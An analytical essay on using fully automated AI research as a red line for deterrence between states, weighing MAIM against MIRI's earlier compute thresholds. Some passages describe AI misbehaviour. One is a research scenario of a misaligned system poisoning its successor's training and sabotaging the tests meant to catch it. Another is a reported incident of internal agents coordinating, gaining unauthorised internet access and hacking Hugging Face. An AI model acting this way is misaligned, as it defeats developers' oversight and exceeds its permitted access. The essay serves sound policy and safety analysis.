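# Fully automated AI research as a trigger for deterrent action between states

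## Deterrence between states and the idea of an intelligence recursion

Deterrence is the use of threats to keep another state from doing something. It became the central idea of nuclear strategy during the Cold War. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) applied it to artificial intelligence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect governments to threaten to sabotage a rival's most dangerous AI projects, and to do so if the threat fails. One possible trigger is the full automation of AI research.

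A government might learn from its intelligence services that AI systems now run the research at a rival country's leading laboratory. The systems pick the experiments, write the code, interpret the results and design their own successors, with no employees involved. The government would have to decide whether this change alone justifies disrupting the work, even though no one has fired a missile or tested a new weapon. Acting could start a wider conflict, but waiting could leave the government facing a rival it can no longer resist.

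### How deterrence works

Mazarr (2021), in *Understanding Deterrence*, distinguishes deterrence, which aims to prevent an action, from compellence, which aims to force one. A government practises deterrence if it warns its rival before any laboratory has handed its research over to AI systems, and compellence if it finds out afterwards and demands that the rival undo the change. Compellence is probably harder here. RAND Corporation researchers note in *What Deters and Why* (2018) that once a state has set its course and begun to prepare, backing down has drawbacks and risks of its own.

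To deter an unwanted action, a state must first decide where that action begins. This boundary is the threshold, the activity or level of capability that would count as dangerous, whether or not anyone has announced it. A threshold becomes a red line when the state communicates it to the rival together with a threat. The state also needs capability (the means to carry out the threat) and will (the readiness to do so). Freedman (2021), in *The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research*, holds that deterrence works best with unambiguous red lines that have stood for some time and protect vital interests. He is much less confident about threats that governments hurriedly make for one-off situations. A red line around automated research would, at least at first, look more like these hurried threats.

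Deterrence depends on whether the rival's leaders believe that a government has the means and the resolve to carry out its threat. A government that has both can still fail to deter if the rival misses the threat or convinces itself that the threat isn't real. Mazarr cites Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1990 as cases in which the United States never made its threat clear, and highly motivated aggressors persuaded themselves that they could seize territory without a decisive American response.

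Schaub (2009) describes an adversary facing a deterrent threat as comparing the expected value of defiance with that of compliance. The deterring state can influence this comparison in two basic ways. It can reduce the benefits of defiance, which is deterrence by denial, or increase the penalties for it, which is deterrence by punishment.

Suppose a government gives its AI project a 60 per cent chance of success, and values success at 100, failure at 0 and holding back at 20. Going ahead is worth 60, so it goes ahead. If a rival threatens sabotage that would cut the chance of success to 15 per cent, going ahead is worth only 15, and the government does better to hold back. The same is true if the rival instead threatens sanctions that would reduce the value of going ahead by 50, to 10. Both results assume that the government believes the threat. If it sees only a 50 per cent chance that the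 rival will follow through, going ahead is worth 37.5 under the threat of sabotage and 35 under the threat of sanctions, so neither threat stops the project.

The value of holding back matters just as much but is easier to overlook. If the government expects its rival to build the same system anyway, holding back may be worth 5 instead of 20, and neither threat works even if the government fully believes it. This illustrates one of Mazarr's main points, that leaders compare a risky course with the alternatives. If the alternatives look ruinous, as they did to Japan's leaders in 1941, even a frightening threat may not deter them. For that reason, Mazarr and the RAND researchers recommend pairing threats with reassurance. They also warn that threats can provoke the conflict they were meant to prevent, for instance when military preparations convince the other side that an attack is coming.

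In Mazarr's reading, most classic studies rate denial as more reliable than punishment. An aggressor can see an army standing in the path of an invasion, but it has to guess whether the defender would carry out a threat to punish it later.

Retaliation and preventive action also differ, chiefly in timing. A state that threatens nuclear retaliation promises to strike back after an attack, and it maintains forces that can survive the attack so that it can keep the promise. If it ever has to strike back, deterrence has already failed, and retaliating will not undo the damage. A state that takes preventive action moves before its rival has done it any harm, because it expects the rival to become too strong later. A preventive threat is easier to believe in one respect, because carrying it out gives the state what it wants by stopping the dangerous project. Preventive action also creates a temptation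 to act early, on uncertain intelligence, before the opportunity passes.

Governments and their advisers have been tempted by preventive attacks before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so they are better evidence that leaders will consider preventive attacks than that they will carry them out.

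### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, considers what governments will do when a rival seems close to building superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, wrote it with Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale AI.

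The Center for AI Safety's *Superintelligence Strategy* newsletter issue lays out the argument for why states would act. A state that built superintelligence and kept control of it could undermine its rivals' security, while one that lost control would endanger everyone. The rivals therefore have reason to stop the project before it finishes, even if they do not know which outcome is coming.

The first branch of the dilemma depends on how much power a controlled superintelligence would bring. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels. A state might gain weapons that let it subdue adversaries in most conflicts while nuclear deterrence still held, such as a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's critical infrastructure. Or it might gain what they call a strategic monopoly, a lead so large that it could dictate terms to all other states, including nuclear powers. A way to locate every missile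 submarine at sea would be a step in that direction, because those submarines guarantee retaliation. All of this is conjecture about technology that does not exist, as they partly acknowledge by leaving room for "unknown unknowns". But their argument only requires the rival to be worried enough to act, even if it is wrong about the weapons.

They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War. Under MAIM each state expects its rivals to disable any AI project that threatens their survival, and so holds back from starting one. A maiming attack is any action to disrupt such a project. The authors arrange the possible responses as a ladder of escalation:

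- espionage, to find out what the rival is doing;
- covert sabotage, which quietly degrades the project and which the victim may take for ordinary technical trouble;
- overt cyberattacks on datacentres (the large halls of chips on which companies train and run AI systems) or on their power supply;
- physical attacks on the same facilities, which the authors think are probably unnecessary;
- broader hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

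Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM "already describes" the situation of the leading AI powers, since large AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage and hard to protect. They estimate that burying a datacentre deep underground would make construction take three to five times as long as usual and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get at it. But they also think states must work to maintain the standoff. They want governments to make the escalation ladder clear to one another so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war, to place datacentres far from cities, and to use inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. They would prefer the standoff to end with states agreeing on a slow, jointly supervised route to superintelligence and sharing the benefits.

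In its list of questions, the paper says it does not advocate attacking other countries' AI facilities and compares its position to that of the analysts who described MAD without wishing for nuclear war. That is fair up to a point, but the paper also recommends that states expand their arsenal of cyberattacks against AI projects, which goes beyond description.

In the older vocabulary of deterrence, MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, because the threat is that the project will fail. It is unusual in that the defending state must sabotage something in its rival's territory, rather than hold ground that the aggressor wants. Denial is usually credible because the defending army is visible, but a state that reveals its means of cyberattack gives the rival a chance to fix the vulnerability. The threats against unrelated assets at the top of the escalation ladder are deterrence by punishment.

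*Superintelligence Strategy* describes the sabotage as both prevention and retaliation. The abstract refers to "preventive sabotage" and the conclusion to a "retaliatory response." The second phrase makes sense only if the bid for dominance already counts as an act of aggression. Prevention is the more accurate word, because the sabotage is supposed to come before the rival has superintelligence, let alone uses it.

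A rival can obey a threat only if it knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks and colleagues usually refer to "destabilizing" AI projects, a term that doesn't specify an event an intelligence officer could look for. They list defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked problems" of AI deterrence, meaning open-ended problems with no clear test of success. Their most specific candidate for a threshold comes from a much older line of thought about machines that build better machines.

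### From self-improving machines to an intelligence recursion

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that a machine with human capabilities "would not take long to outstrip ...".

I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, proposed a mechanism for an intelligence recursion. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) began from the premise that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In the extracts collected on the website organism.earth, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines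 could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

The first steps of this argument are close to true by definition, but the explosion also requires each round of improvement to make the next one come quickly enough. Good simply called the result unquestionable. In a longer version of the passage, found in a book excerpt on Bookmate, he wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That passage contains an early form of both branches of the MAIM dilemma.

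Later writers mostly called the idea "recursive self-improvement" and pictured a single program rewriting its own code. Hendrycks and colleagues instead picture an organisation. They use "intelligence recursion" to mean fully autonomous AI research and development by a large population of AI systems that together design the next generation. They ask the reader to imagine an AI system that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human, and then to imagine 10,000 copies of it. Naive multiplication gives the labour of a million researchers. They do not claim a millionfold speedup, but point out that even a tenfold speedup would compress a decade of AI development into a year.

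The change of picture matters for deterrence in two ways. First, it makes recursion a question of staffing and equipment. A laboratory needs AI systems that can do the job human researchers do now and enough chips to run a great many of them, but those systems need no mysterious ability to see into their own code. Second, the newer term separates the process from its outcome. A recursion is something a laboratory does, and an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement speeds up the next and capability rises very fast, is one possible result. Improvements might also level off. A government that made recursion its threshold would therefore be threatening to act on an activity before anyone knew how it would turn out.

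Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish fully automated AI research from the AI-assisted research that laboratories were already doing at the time. The difference is clear at the extremes. In assisted research, a scientist decides what to investigate, has an AI system write the code or run the analysis, and then judges the results. In fully automated research, AI systems do all of this, including choosing the direction, and people see at most the finished model.

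A wide range of mostly automated research lies between these extremes. AI systems might propose and run nearly every experiment while a handful of people choose among research programmes, approve large expenditures of computing power, and keep the authority to stop the work. It is hard to tell from an organisation chart whether those people direct the research or merely approve it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that meaningful human inspection would greatly slow a recursion, so a laboratory in a hurry has a standing reason to reduce those people's role.

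A laboratory can automate its research a little at a time, and deterrence theorists know this problem from other settings. Mazarr describes "salami slicing", in which a state makes a long series of small moves, none large enough to justify a major response, until the situation has changed for good. In his examples the state does this on purpose, but a laboratory could do it without any strategic intent, by handing over one more task each month because the AI system had become better at it.

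Strategists disagree about which point in this gradual process, if any, should trigger a threatened attack. Some would set the trigger at full automation, the recursion itself. Others want an earlier threshold because they fear that a rival would have no time to respond once research was fully automated. Still others reject any trigger for attack and want governments to negotiate a limit instead. They disagree because they have different views on whether anyone can define full automation well enough to use it as a threshold, how large a lead it would give, whether a rival could detect it in time to act, and whether the governments concerned treat it as a danger line at all.

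## The case for making fully automated research the threshold

Hendrycks and his co-authors make the most developed case for setting the threshold at full automation. Some critics of *Superintelligence Strategy* complained that MAIM had no red lines. Six months after the paper appeared, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that an intelligence recursion is a specific activity worth deterring. They wrote that "disruption would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were designing the next generation entirely on their own.

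### Monopoly or loss of control

The argument for this threshold starts from the dilemma behind MAIM and adds the premise that fully automated AI research is the most plausible way for one state to reach superintelligence well ahead of the others. The result could be a strategic monopoly or a loss of control that endangers everyone, including the state's allies. Every other state therefore has reason to stop such research, whatever the builder intends.

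The conclusion holds even if the builder is not hostile. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. The American government might be sincere, but once it had a monopoly on superintelligence, nobody could hold it or the next administration to that promise. Good intentions would also not protect other states if the builder lost control of the system.

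Oddly, better safety research would do little to reassure a rival. If American researchers could control their systems more reliably, a runaway recursion would become less likely but an American monopoly more likely. An ally, however, might be content to let a friendly state get ahead, and would worry mainly about loss of control. Hendrycks and Khoja say that allies would "justifiably be gravely concerned" about a recursion. This claim is weaker, and more believable, than saying that allies would help sabotage it.

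The premises leave out some possibilities. A recursion might stall before it produces superintelligence, or the builder might get superintelligence, keep control of it, and still not dominate anyone. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that even AI systems far better than people might not speed up technology much, because someone still has to run physical experiments and build supply chains. Rivals might also catch up as the technology spreads.

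A government that is unsure of the premises can still have a reason to act. Suppose it puts the harm from a rival's recursion, whether through monopoly or loss of control, at 100, and its expected losses from a sabotage campaign at 10. If sabotage always worked, it would be worth attempting once the government saw more than a 10 per cent chance of the harm. If sabotage worked half the time, that chance would have to exceed 20 per cent. But if the campaign might start a war, raising the expected losses to 50, a method that works half the time would only break even when the harm was certain. The conclusion that every state has reason to stop a recursion therefore depends heavily on the claim that sabotage brings small losses and is unlikely to escalate.

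Chan and colleagues lend some support to both feared outcomes. The 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. They add that this prospect could lead rivals to take or threaten pre-emptive action, but they cite *Superintelligence Strategy* itself for that point, so it is not independent confirmation. They advise countries to clarify "whether and how" they would deter others from scaling up automated AI research, but do not recommend that countries do so.

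In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, describe how a laboratory could lose control of AI. It might unknowingly hand its research to a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The system could influence the training of its successor so that it shares those goals, and sabotage the tests that would reveal the problem. The laboratory would then trust the successor with even more of the research, and each generation would be more capable than the last. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01 per cent of what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) do inside the leading companies.

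Nobody has observed a full cycle of this kind, but developers have temporarily lost control of large groups of agents. Chan and colleagues recount that in July 2026 OpenAI had roughly 1,200 internal agents working on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They were not designing their successors, so the incident is better evidence that developers can fail to contain AI systems than that a recursion would permanently escape control.

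### A million artificial researchers

*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the example of 10,000 copies of an AI system, each working at 100 times human pace, to argue that this route to superintelligence is plausible. Each copy would do a year of human work in under four days. A laboratory with a suitable AI system would only need the chips to run the copies, instead of having to find or train 10,000 more world-class scientists.

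Hendrycks used larger numbers in a podcast interview, Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025). He described a company with about 200 researchers that suddenly has 100,000, each working 100 times as fast as a person, which would multiply its research labour by 50,000. Chan and colleagues reach a similar scale, estimating that one leading developer's existing chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers if expert-level AI systems cost about as much to run as today's systems do. Leading companies employ only thousands of researchers.

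Research speeds up by less than the increase in labour, because researchers duplicate each other's work and queue for the same chips, and a single training run can last three months or more. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for this by falling back on a tenfold speed-up. A laboratory that went from 1,000 human researchers to the equivalent of a million, a thousandfold increase, would reach that speed-up even if progress rose only with the cube root of research labour.

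Steps that AI systems cannot speed up are a more serious obstacle. If such steps take up a tenth of research time today, research can never go more than ten times faster, however many artificial researchers the laboratory adds. If they take up a fifth, the limit is five times. The tenfold figure therefore depends less on the number of researchers than on the share of the work that AI cannot speed up, and growth models and early data do not settle how large that share is.

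If the speed-up did happen, it could turn a lead of months into one of years. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and does ten years' worth of research in a year, while its rival continues at the ordinary pace. At the end of the year the leader is nine and a half years ahead. This assumes that the rival neither steals the results nor starts a recursion of its own, and that the leader's speed-up lasts all year. Such a lead would answer an objection that Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to two critics of MAIM, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney. They doubt that one state could gain a decisive advantage, since American and Chinese AI capabilities are probably only months apart.

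### What the laboratories expect

Hendrycks and Khoja also claim that most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that a temporary lead could become "a durable advantage" because AI systems can eventually help to make smarter ones. They also quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on how different the rate of progress would be if a decade's worth of research took a year, or a month. Both remarks are conditional, so they show that the two men take the possibility seriously, but not that their companies are planning for it.

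By late 2026 there was stronger evidence that companies planned to automate AI research fully. Pistillo and colleagues report that leading companies expect to hand over all their AI research and development to AI agents between 2027 and 2028. They also quote an industry expectation that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself" once AI models help build their successors. These are still forecasts, and Pistillo and colleagues find that people still set the broad direction of research and make its most consequential decisions.

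Companies that need to raise enormous sums have a motive to predict their own dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states cannot base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong. Their reply seems right, though limited. Chinese intelligence analysts can read the same statements as investors, and an American company that predicts it will gain a durable lead gives the Chinese government a reason to prepare, even if the prediction is mostly salesmanship.

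States that prepare to attack may still not do so. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepts that a recursion is how a state would gain a dominant position, and calls it the obvious thing to do. But he doubts that rivals would recognise the danger in time, or risk a war over it if they did. He notes that states have rarely carried out preventive strikes, even when these made strategic sense, and that North Korea correctly gambled that nobody would go far enough to stop its nuclear programme.

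Hendrycks and Khoja answer a similar objection by pointing out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have the job of spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it. They add that many American security analysts understand the stakes, and that Chinese analysts are presumably just as alert. This is a good reason to expect governments to have the means of sabotage ready, but it isn't much evidence that a president would use them.

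### Why an activity and not a level of capability

A government with these fears could instead threaten to act when a rival's AI systems reach a certain level of capability. But AI capabilities have many other uses. For example, the programming skill that lets an AI system improve another AI model also lets it repair a bank's software. A threat against every system above some level of skill would threaten much of the rival's economy, so the rival would have little reason to give in.

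The most familiar candidate for the threshold is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI that can do the intellectual work of a typical person. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that people define the term in different ways and keep changing the definition. AI systems are also uneven in their abilities. Hendrycks would not be surprised if they were doing most of the work in published mathematics before he had a robot that could fold his laundry. A government warned to stop short of AGI can't tell how far it may go, or whether it has already gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja defend some ambiguity in red lines, but they call AGI a "vacuous" threshold that would not shape a rival's expectations. Superintelligence is a more distinct threshold, but by the time a rival reached it, it would probably be too late to stop the project.

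A laboratory can choose not to fully automate its AI research. A government that respects this threshold can still keep its best AI models, sell them and use them in research, as long as people continue to direct the work. This makes a deterrent threat more likely to succeed, because the government loses much less by complying than it would by giving up advanced AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage is useful even against a state that is determined to build superintelligence. If rivals are much more likely to sabotage a recursion than research under human direction, the determined state has a reason to choose the slower method. Other states benefit too, because people are then present to notice when something goes wrong. But the threat also gives the state a reason to hide a recursion, or to keep a few employees to approve whatever the AI systems propose.

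Safety concerns had already led others to propose a similar limit. In 2024, an international group of scientists, including Turing Award winners, proposed that AI systems should not be able to upgrade themselves or one another without explicit human approval and help. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), the criteria for meaningful approval remained unclear. The scientists' proposal shows that there are reasons for such a limit besides fear of a foreign monopoly, but it is not evidence that states should enforce the limit by sabotage.

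The appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* also lists sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology as critical capabilities, and it isn't obvious why automated research should be the one that triggers an attack.

Hendrycks said in his interview with Frazier that expert-level virology is dangerous mainly because terrorists might get hold of it. The great powers have a shared interest in preventing that, so he did not think this capability would lead them to sabotage each other's projects. He was less sure about cyberattack, saying "Maybe some form of cyber could." He thought other capabilities could be more destabilising, such as AI that reveals the positions of nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers.

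The list mixes dangers that call for cooperation with dangers that might provoke an attack. Virology is not a serious alternative to recursion as a trigger, but the submarine example is harder to dismiss. A laboratory with people firmly in charge might build a system that can track missile submarines, and a nuclear-armed rival would then have much the same reason to sabotage that system as to sabotage a recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that the ability to produce breakthroughs faster than everyone else matters more than any single weapon, and that a recursion would provide that ability. This is a good argument for making recursion the most important threshold, but not the only one. If a government drew its red line at recursion alone, its rival might believe it could do anything short of that without provoking a response.

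### If the recursion is slow, or shared

If full automation only doubled the pace of research, the leader in the earlier example would finish the year 18 months ahead instead of nine and a half years. Its rival would have more time to steal the results or automate its own research, so the fear of a monopoly would be much weaker. The rival could also safely watch for a few months before deciding what to do, so it would have little reason to attack as soon as research became fully automated.

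The danger of losing control would shrink less. Pistillo and colleagues argue that this danger does not depend on an intelligence explosion, because misaligned AI agents could compromise their successors even if AI progressed at an ordinary pace, although people would have more time to catch them. But this argument applies almost as well to a laboratory that has automated most of its research and kept a few people. It supports closer supervision of automated research in general, but gives no particular reason to set the threshold at full automation.

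Proponents can fairly reply that nobody will know at the outset whether a recursion will be slow, and that a rival that waits to find out may learn too late to act. Their case for acting at the start therefore depends on whether a fast recursion is likely enough to justify the risks of sabotage.

Hendrycks told Frazier that states would try to prevent an intelligence explosion unless it took place under "more agreeable conditions", with clear sharing of the benefits or a more multilateral arrangement. Much depends on what the builder shares. If it distributes new medicines or some of the profits, it keeps its monopoly and can stop sharing whenever it likes. To end the monopoly, it would have to give its rivals joint control of the project or equally capable systems of their own.

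Even then, the AI systems might escape everyone's control, and joint ownership would not by itself make them safer. If rivals agreed to tolerate a shared recursion, their threshold would become full automation without their consent, which an intelligence officer could not recognise from the laboratory's activity alone. States outside the agreement would also object much as before. A joint American and Chinese recursion might satisfy Washington and Beijing, but Russia and India would still face a monopoly, held by two states instead of one.

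## The case for a threshold that comes earlier

A government could share all the fears behind the recursion threshold and still think it comes too late. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has developed this objection most fully. Its researchers expect superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, and they want governments to halt AI development well before AI systems can do the research themselves. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis agreed with Hendrycks and colleagues that states will not simply accept a rival's unrestricted AI development, but he doubted that the sabotage threats they describe would restrain it.

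### Seven conditions for deterrence

Abecassis drew on Mazarr and other writers on deterrence for a checklist. Deterrence succeeds, in his account, if:

1. the rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line;
2. the deterring state can monitor the red line;
3. it can communicate the red line clearly;
4. it credibly has the means to carry out its threat;
5. it credibly has the will to do so;
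6. the threatened cost outweighs what the rival stands to gain;
7. the rival's leaders respond to costs and benefits, even if imperfectly.

Full automation fits the first condition poorly. Other states fear a strategic monopoly or a loss of control, and a recursion is only one way either could happen. Hendrycks and Khoja call it the most plausible path to AI dominance, which allows for others. A laboratory might also approach full automation so gradually that it never visibly crosses the line.

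A laboratory might gain much of the feared lead without crossing the red line of full automation. Suppose people keep the tasks that take up a tenth of research time today, such as choosing directions and approving large experiments, and AI systems do everything else 100 times faster. Research as a whole would go about nine times faster, close to the tenfold speed-up that worries Hendrycks and colleagues, with people still directing the work. This assumes that people do their share as quickly as before, which is generous, since they would have far more results to read.

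A state also needs enough time to act once its rival has crossed the threshold. MIRI describes a response to the deployment of automated researchers as coming "as late in the game as one could possibly react".

### When only a decision is left

The margin is thin because an AI model able to automate research may exist for months before anyone uses it that way. A company might train a model to write software, sell it to banks and hospitals, and have its own engineers use it. No rival would bomb a datacentre over that. But if the model is good enough, the company's managers can at any time tell thousands of copies to design the next model without human direction. They don't need a new training run or building to do this. They may not even need more chips, if Chan and colleagues are right about how many artificial researchers a leading developer's existing chips could support.

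Arms-control specialists call a dash from permitted activity to a dangerous capability a breakout. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that a regime built on threats of sabotage works only if states can detect a violation and respond to it in less time than the violator needs to break out. If a government's spies need three months to confirm a recursion, its leaders need one month to decide, and its saboteurs need two more, they will be too late to stop any recursion that brings a decisive lead within six months. Estimates of how long a recursion would take run from days to years, so nobody knows whether a threshold at full automation would leave enough time. A threshold at an earlier stage would also give states the time between that stage and the start of the recursion.

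The obvious fix is to move the red line one step earlier, from using models that can automate AI research to developing them. MIRI considers this and finds it difficult too. Developers tend to improve many of a model's abilities at once, so a company that wants the best programming model will probably also get one that is better at AI research, whether or not it intended to. Developers cannot reliably predict how capable their next model will be, and they can make an existing model considerably more capable through further training or by giving it tools and software that let it work on long tasks. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance. To be safe, it would have to draw the line around advanced general-purpose AI as a whole. Hendrycks and Khoja want to avoid a line that broad because a rival would give up much more by complying with it.

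Barnett and Scher expect breakout times to be very short once AI systems can automate research, even with limited computing power. States that wait until such systems exist might therefore have to delete them and return to weaker ones. Anyone with access to a model's files can copy them, and Barnett and Scher concede that it would be hard to verify that a country had deleted a model.

### Does sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

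MIRI argues that attacks would mostly delay a rival's project. This weakens the case for a late threshold, which might still work if a single attack could end the project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could restart from the last good saved copy. A worm designed to wreck hardware would have to spread across chips of different makes, in datacentres run by different companies, before anyone switched off the power. It would also be hard to reach enough of the chips with missiles or drones, and using them would expose the attacker to retaliation.

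The main historical evidence is Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used to attack Iran's uranium enrichment centrifuges around 2010. MIRI gives an estimate that it affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the share of machines broken doesn't measure how much time the programme lost, and saboteurs who want to stay hidden have a reason to break only a few at a time. A state openly attacking a datacentre's power supply would have no such reason to limit the damage.

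In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, which they would probably not have done if the Stuxnet worm had ended Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran still had not built a bomb by then. Fifteen years of sanctions, negotiation and sabotage had together kept it from building one, and it is hard to say how much the sabotage contributed.

Abecassis also reports on tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments and AI companies in an imagined crisis. In two of them, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed both sides, but he had yet to see a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He calls this a limited sample, and MIRI does not give the number of games. A more serious problem is that whoever runs an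 exercise largely decides how much damage an attack does, so the games are better evidence of what informed people expect from sabotage than of what it would achieve.

Suppose each successful attack delays a project by two months, and the attacker manages one every six months. The project then makes four months of progress in every six, so a year's work takes 18 months. If both sides do this to each other, neither falls behind. Barnett and Scher also worry that the attacks may not be repeatable. The victim learns about a weakness from each one, and the supply of usable methods might shrink to nothing as defences improve.

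Delay may not be enough to deter a government that thinks its survival is at stake. MIRI infers that the deterring state would then have to threaten wider punishment, with a much greater danger of war. It allows that cautious leaders might still hold back from a project that rivals would probably wreck, even if the gamble looked worthwhile in theory. Hendrycks and Khoja set a lower standard for success, which is to hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify. Delay is a large part of that goal, but it has to come early enough for states to use the time.

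Timing also affects how well the attacks work. With 2025 methods, training a large model takes thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, but running a finished model takes much less bandwidth. Saboteurs who act before a research-capable model exists therefore have a few large targets. Once such a model exists, the laboratory can spread copies of it across many sites. Producing each successor would still require large training runs, so saboteurs would still have targets, but research could continue between attacks.

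### Red lines at chip factories and datacentres

MIRI proposes setting the red line earlier, at the physical inputs of AI, which are either the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacentres. A state would threaten to act when a rival assembled the means to build dangerous AI, long before the AI existed.

These inputs are unusually easy to monitor. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest circuits. China's emerging supply chain complicates monitoring. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a state that lost its chips and factories might need a decade or more to rebuild them. A laboratory that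 already had a trained model and a full datacentre would not face that delay.

The 2025 essay gives no figures for its red lines, but this later draft treaty from the same institute does. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, and require approval for runs above 10²². Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. These lines come early, since according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model to take more than 10²⁵ FLOP, over ten times the proposed limit. People could keep using existing models but could not train them much further.

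Scher and colleagues explicitly aim to halt progress before anyone creates AI systems that can automate AI research. They warn that such systems could shorten the path to superintelligence and set off rapid, uncontrollable gains in capability. The systems would also be hard to police, because inspectors can tell fairly easily whether a datacentre is training a new model, but it is much harder to tell whether an existing model is serving customers or doing forbidden research. The draft treaty has no separate threshold for research by AI systems. It restricts work that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, whether people or AI systems do it. Scher and colleagues also suggest that inspectors examine training data for signs that a developer is teaching models to automate AI research.

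The research ban is easiest to enforce while people do the research. The draft relies on interviews with scientists, records of where they work, and whistleblowers. These methods are feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, but they would not catch AI systems doing banned research on the orders of a few loyal managers. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much. By late 2026, leading companies expected to hand all their AI research to AI agents in 2027 or 2028, so a government that adopted the plan then would have had far less time to rely on these methods than Scher and colleagues assumed.

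An earlier threshold still involves the threat of attack. The draft authorises sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes as a last resort against any state that tries to build superintelligence, including states that never signed. Signatories would agree not to treat such action as aggression or retaliate for it.

### The price of acting early

MIRI acknowledges that its red lines would delay some benefits of advanced AI. Scher and colleagues describe more drawbacks to their proposed halt, which might last for decades. It would sacrifice useful capabilities and the American lead, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They would exempt narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, and they think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the remaining drawbacks. The proposal will appeal less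 to readers who think extinction is much less likely, or who doubt that a halt would reduce the risk.

An earlier threshold also weakens the deterrent by making it less attractive to hold back. In the example of a government weighing its AI project, holding back was worth 20 and going ahead under threat of sabotage was worth 15, so the threat worked. If holding back also means giving up advanced chips, it might be worth only 10, and the same threat fails. The threat would work again only if attacks on chip factories and datacentres cut the project's chance of success below 10 per cent. They might, since these are better targets than a scattered population of AI researchers.

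The benefits depend on a danger that is still uncertain. In 2026 IFP, an American think tank, found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but concluded that the resulting acceleration and its risks are less well understood. It favoured some preparation and warned that a political backlash could lead to poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans.

Earlier red lines also have difficulty meeting the first condition on the checklist. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount required falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need anyone's approval. A rival could then reach the dangerous outcome without crossing the line. For this reason,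 the draft bans research as well as large training runs, and Scher and colleagues want the power to lower the limits. They admit that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and that their numbers are guesses.

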